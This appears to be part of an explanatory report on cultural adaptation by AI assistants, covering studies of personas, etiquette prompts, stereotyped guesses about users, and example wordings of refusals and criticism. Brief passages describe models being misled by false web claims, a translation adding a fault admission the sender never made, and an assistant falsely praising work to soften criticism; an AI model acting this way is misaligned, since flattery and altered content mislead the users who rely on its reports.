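Guessing would give 50% in the first column, so models are better at recognizing the right behaviour than at recommending it. The last row shows that a false claim can easily mislead them. If a web page contains the claim that Thais give direct criticism, the model will probably answer as if it were true. When the researchers blocked the false claim inside two of the models, the models' accuracy returned to about the level in the second row, so the claim had not erased what they had learned.

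To account for people who don't share all their culture's norms, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, invented 60 users from six cultures. Each user followed some norms about health and rejected others, and earlier chats revealed these attitudes. GPT-5.2 then answered health questions, and an automated judge checked each answer against a list of suitable adjustments. GPT-5.2 made only 6.5% of the adjustments for norms that the user followed, and 22% when it was told outright which norms these were.

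For norms that the user rejected, the figure was 52%, but it was 47% when the model knew nothing about the user, so most of the score came from the model's usual answer. The low scores may also exaggerate the problem, because a good answer about a rash doesn't need to accommodate every norm on a list. *CultureForest* (2026) reports that models' open-ended responses generally violated norms less than 1% of the time and were often neutral. Models seem to ignore norms far more often than they break them. An assistant can't stay neutral about manner when it refuses a request, though, because it has to word the refusal somehow.

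### Four ways to adapt

A developer can train a model on a norm, as the taarof study did with some success. Without such training, an assistant could answer in the user's language, take the role of a person from the user's culture, follow written instructions about etiquette, or ask the user for the information it needs.

Having a model answer in another language gives different results from having it answer in English as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two methods in 12 languages other than English with eight models, using 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. In the first method, the model received a translated question and answered in that language, and the researchers translated the answer back into English. In the second, the model answered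 the original question in English "as a native speaker" of the language.

One question was about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when his partner criticizes him. Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship and wasn't an attack. Answering in English as a "native Korean speaker", it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

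Won and Hu also made the models choose one of three courses of action. One was redirection, which includes compromise, mediation and raising the matter in another way.

| Recommended action | Ordinary English | In the other language | As a "native speaker", in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirect | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

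The persona shifted the advice away from confrontation only about a third as much as changing the language did. It also used more friendly and positive words, but gave less concrete advice and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. A second automated judge agreed on the direction of 12 of the 13 average differences in style and guidance.

Nobody asked Korean speakers which advice they would give or prefer, so the study can't show that either method is more faithful to Korean norms. It does show that a persona is a poor substitute for the language itself, and that changing the language can change what an assistant recommends as well as how it sounds.

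Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested written instructions by having GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. In one, the employee refused to attend an event outside working hours, and in another, the employee disagreed with an unrealistic timeline. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated every version from 1 to 7.

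| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Just translate | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Translate politely for a Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| The same, with rules of Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both tailored prompts produced significantly more appropriate emails than the plain one, but the gains were small, and adding etiquette rules helped little beyond naming the reader. The emails changed most visibly in how they addressed the supervisor. The plain translation kept the first name and added a general mark of respect, while the etiquette prompt produced a family name with a job title.

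The emails hardly became less direct, even though the etiquette prompt stated that Japanese writers avoid direct refusals. But the researchers classified only four to six expressions for directness under each prompt, so they could have missed a real change.

One change affected the content as well as the manner. The English email asking for a later deadline blamed an outdated dashboard. The etiquette version added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as a polite formula, but it admits a fault that the sender never admitted. The raters didn't see the English emails, so they couldn't have marked the etiquette version down for adding the admission.

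*PragAlign* takes the fourth approach. It drafts replies for users to send, and sorts the relevant facts, such as who will read the reply, into observed, inferred and unknown. It asks the user one question if an unknown fact could change the reply, and otherwise goes ahead. It doesn't try to infer the right reply from a cultural label.

Nine Chinese speakers ranked *PragAlign*'s replies against a plain draft and a draft written with general advice about relationship and tone. *PragAlign* got the best average rank (1.61, against 2.31 for the plain draft and 2.08 for the draft with general advice). Three Japanese speakers ranked Japanese versions and placed the plain draft slightly higher (1.87, against 1.97 for *PragAlign*), but there was no significant difference overall.

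The two groups chose the same best method in 5 of the 10 scenarios, and it was *PragAlign* in four of the five. This is weak evidence of shared taste, because two groups picking at random among three methods would agree on about three scenarios on average, and on five or more about a fifth of the time. *PragAlign* could also use the user's answer to its question, which the other methods never received. The Chinese raters may therefore have preferred its responses more because they were better informed than because they were more polite, which would still be a good reason for an assistant to ask.

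### The case for adapting

Every assistant has some manner, so if it treats all users alike, it gives them all the manners of one culture or one company. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual default as Anglophone and direct. The models' default ratings of everyday behaviour are consistent with this, since they resembled the models' portrayal of the United States.

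Culture is only part of the explanation, though. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost entirely stopped apologizing for refusals within two years, and no country's manners change that fast, so the developers' choices evidently matter a great deal. It makes little difference to a user who finds the responses rude whether the cause is American culture or a training decision.

A default can also spread through what people write with an assistant's help. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to an imaginary boss in their own languages. Each wrote a request, a refusal and a disagreement: one without help, one with a blunt AI draft and one with a heavily softened AI draft. The researchers counted softening expressions, such as apologies and polite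 request forms, per 100 words.

| | Change with blunt draft | Change with softened draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American writers | 0.53 | 4.90 |

Without a draft, the Japanese participants used more of these expressions. With one, both groups' writing changed most when the draft was in the other culture's style. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but much of this pattern would appear even if everyone submitted whatever draft they got. A matching draft is close to what the person would have written anyway, so it can't change their writing much. On average, participants kept most of the draft, which made up at least 87% of the words they sent.

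The stronger conclusion is that people will send a message in a manner that isn't theirs. The researchers picked the drafts for the greatest contrast, and no real boss read the emails, so the experiment can't show what harm this does. Participants who accepted a foreign style may not even have minded it.

Misjudged tone can cause problems. Cox and colleagues warn that people in some cultures may miss the point of indirect feedback or find it manipulative, and they recommend adapting the language to reduce this risk. Tenzer's experiment gives some idea of the size of such effects, as Japanese readers were less willing to comply with the plainly translated emails, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

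### The case against

To adapt automatically, an assistant has to guess who the user is, and models guess from stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a user never stated their background but talked about things stereotypically associated with Asians. When the user asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

An assistant can guess correctly about a group and still be wrong about a person in it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to predict how 1,000 people had answered a survey on values, using short profiles that included each person's age, education and continent.

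With the profile, GPT-5.1's predictions matched people's answers slightly better (an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.58 without it). But for 81% of the people, its predictions were closer to their group's typical answers than their own answers were. The comparable figure among real people from the same group was about 50%.

Part of this is unavoidable. If a profile gives only someone's group, the group's typical answer is usually the best guess, even for a better model, because the profile doesn't show how that person differs from the rest of the group. A conversation could show more of this, but with a conversation instead of a profile, GPT-5.1's predictions fitted people slightly worse than with no information about them. These predictions were about values, and people's preferences in manner may be easier or harder to predict.

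Guessing could also be unfair. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with someone's personal preference. The models favoured the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings, and the norm more often in much of Asia and the Middle East. An assistant with this bias might give an American the blunt criticism she asked for, but soften it for an Indian who asked for the same thing. People in five countries also judged the situations and agreed with each other least when judging their own culture, which may mean that those who know a norm best are the least willing to treat it as a rule.

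Some users may not want social manners from a machine. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a 2017 survey by Brandtzaeg and Følstad in which most chatbot users gave productivity as their main motive. It also describes a study in which expressing sympathy made a chatbot seem more caring to people who read its conversation, but not, overall, to people who used it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and neither finding is about refusals. Still, the findings suggest that users may care less about an assistant's manner than raters do.

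Finally, the user may take a hinted refusal for consent. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese employee who is asked by the boss whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. and may show hesitation by replying "it is possible", which an American would hear as a yes. An assistant that refuses too plainly may annoy the user, but a user who doesn't notice a hinted refusal can miss a deadline. It is safer for the assistant to be plain when it doesn't know how the user will read a hint.

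### Fixing the message and varying the words

Both cases allow a middle position, in which the assistant states the same decision and facts clearly to everyone but varies the wording, and users can choose the manner they prefer. In *PragAlign*, the Chinese and Japanese groups of raters tended to agree about facts and commitments but differ over brevity, boundaries and the length of explanations. Because only three raters were Japanese, this is at most a hint that people want the same message in different forms.

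It is hard to change an assistant's wording without also changing what it says. The etiquette prompt led to an added confession in the deadline email, and answering in another language changed which action models recommended. An assistant therefore has to decide what to say before it chooses how to say it, and the developer has to check that the wording hasn't changed the content.

Take Ana's earlier request that the assistant fill the gaps in her data with invented survey figures. It could refuse in any of these ways:

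| Manner | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Plain | "No, I won't invent figures, because readers would take them for real answers. I can draft a short survey instead." |
| Apologetic | "I'm very sorry, but I won't invent figures, because readers would take them for real answers. If it would help, I could draft a short survey instead." |
| Reason first | "Readers would take invented figures for real answers, so I won't make any up. I can draft a short survey instead." |
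| Hinted | "Figures like these usually come from a survey. It may be worth thinking about how to collect them." |

The wording of a refusal should make clear to Ana that she won't get the figures, why she won't, and what the assistant can do instead. The first three refusals do this. The third is as clear as the other two, though it puts the explanation first, as many of the Farsi refusals in the government institutes' test did. The hinted refusal is not clear enough, a fault it shares with Zheng's partial compliance. Ana could reasonably reply, "Good idea, but put some numbers in for now," without realizing that the assistant had already declined.

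A drawback of the middle position is that some people may find an explicit "I won't" rude in itself, and no apology will fully make up for it. A conventional formula such as the Japanese "it's a little difficult" could avoid the offense. But an assistant can't be sure that everyone who writes to it in Japanese will recognize the formula as a refusal, so it would have to add a clear statement anyway.

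With criticism, there is more room for indirectness. Suppose Ana's project budget counts the same grant twice, which leaves the project €8,000 short.

| Manner | Criticism |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "You counted the grant twice, so the project is €8,000 short. Fix this before you submit the budget." |
| Warm | "The schedule is clear and realistic. The budget needs fixing before you submit it, because the grant appears twice and the project is €8,000 short." |
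| Implicit | "If you submit this budget, the project will run €8,000 short, because the grant appears twice." |
| Vague | "It might be worth taking another look at the funding." |

This time Ana needs to learn what is wrong and how serious it is. The first three responses tell her, provided that the praise in the warm one is true. If the assistant praises a bad schedule to soften the criticism, it is being sycophantic. The vague response fails because Ana might glance at the funding, see nothing odd and submit the budget.

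The implicit response resembles the robot advice that Chinese participants accepted more readily than Germans or Americans did. It neither tells Ana what to do nor says the mistake is hers, so it threatens her negative and positive face less than the blunt response. It would probably also satisfy the Thai norm of pointing out errors indirectly. An assistant can be indirect about blame and what the user should do, as long as it is direct about the problem.

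### Letting the user choose

Several research groups want users to control an assistant's style. *Mind the Style* (2026) recommends following people's stated preferences instead of their demographics, and *HiCAP* (2026) warns that giving each culture a typical personality hides the differences between individuals. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), some participants liked workplace messages that matched a detailed profile of them, while others found the matched messages too excited and preferred generic ones.

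Tenzer and colleagues suggest that users could pick a cultural profile, such as "Japanese workplace" or "U.S. workplace". This is useful for someone who is writing to a Japanese supervisor and may know little about Japanese etiquette. It is less suitable for setting how the assistant speaks to the user, since a Japanese user who wants blunt feedback shouldn't have to choose a U.S. profile to get it. Settings such as "formal", "brief" or "gentle" would let her choose the manner directly.

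The same distinction matters when a user makes a claim about norms. If Ana says that Thais love blunt criticism and asks how to correct a colleague in Bangkok, the assistant should question the claim, but it can take her word for it if she says that she would like blunt criticism herself.

Many people never change their settings, so the developer still has to choose a default. In Japanese, that includes a level of formality, because the assistant has to pick a verb ending before it knows anything about the user. Seaborn's Japanese participants usually gave their ideal assistant a formal one. An assistant can follow the ordinary conventions of the language a person writes in without guessing their nationality or values, and the user can always ask for something more casual.
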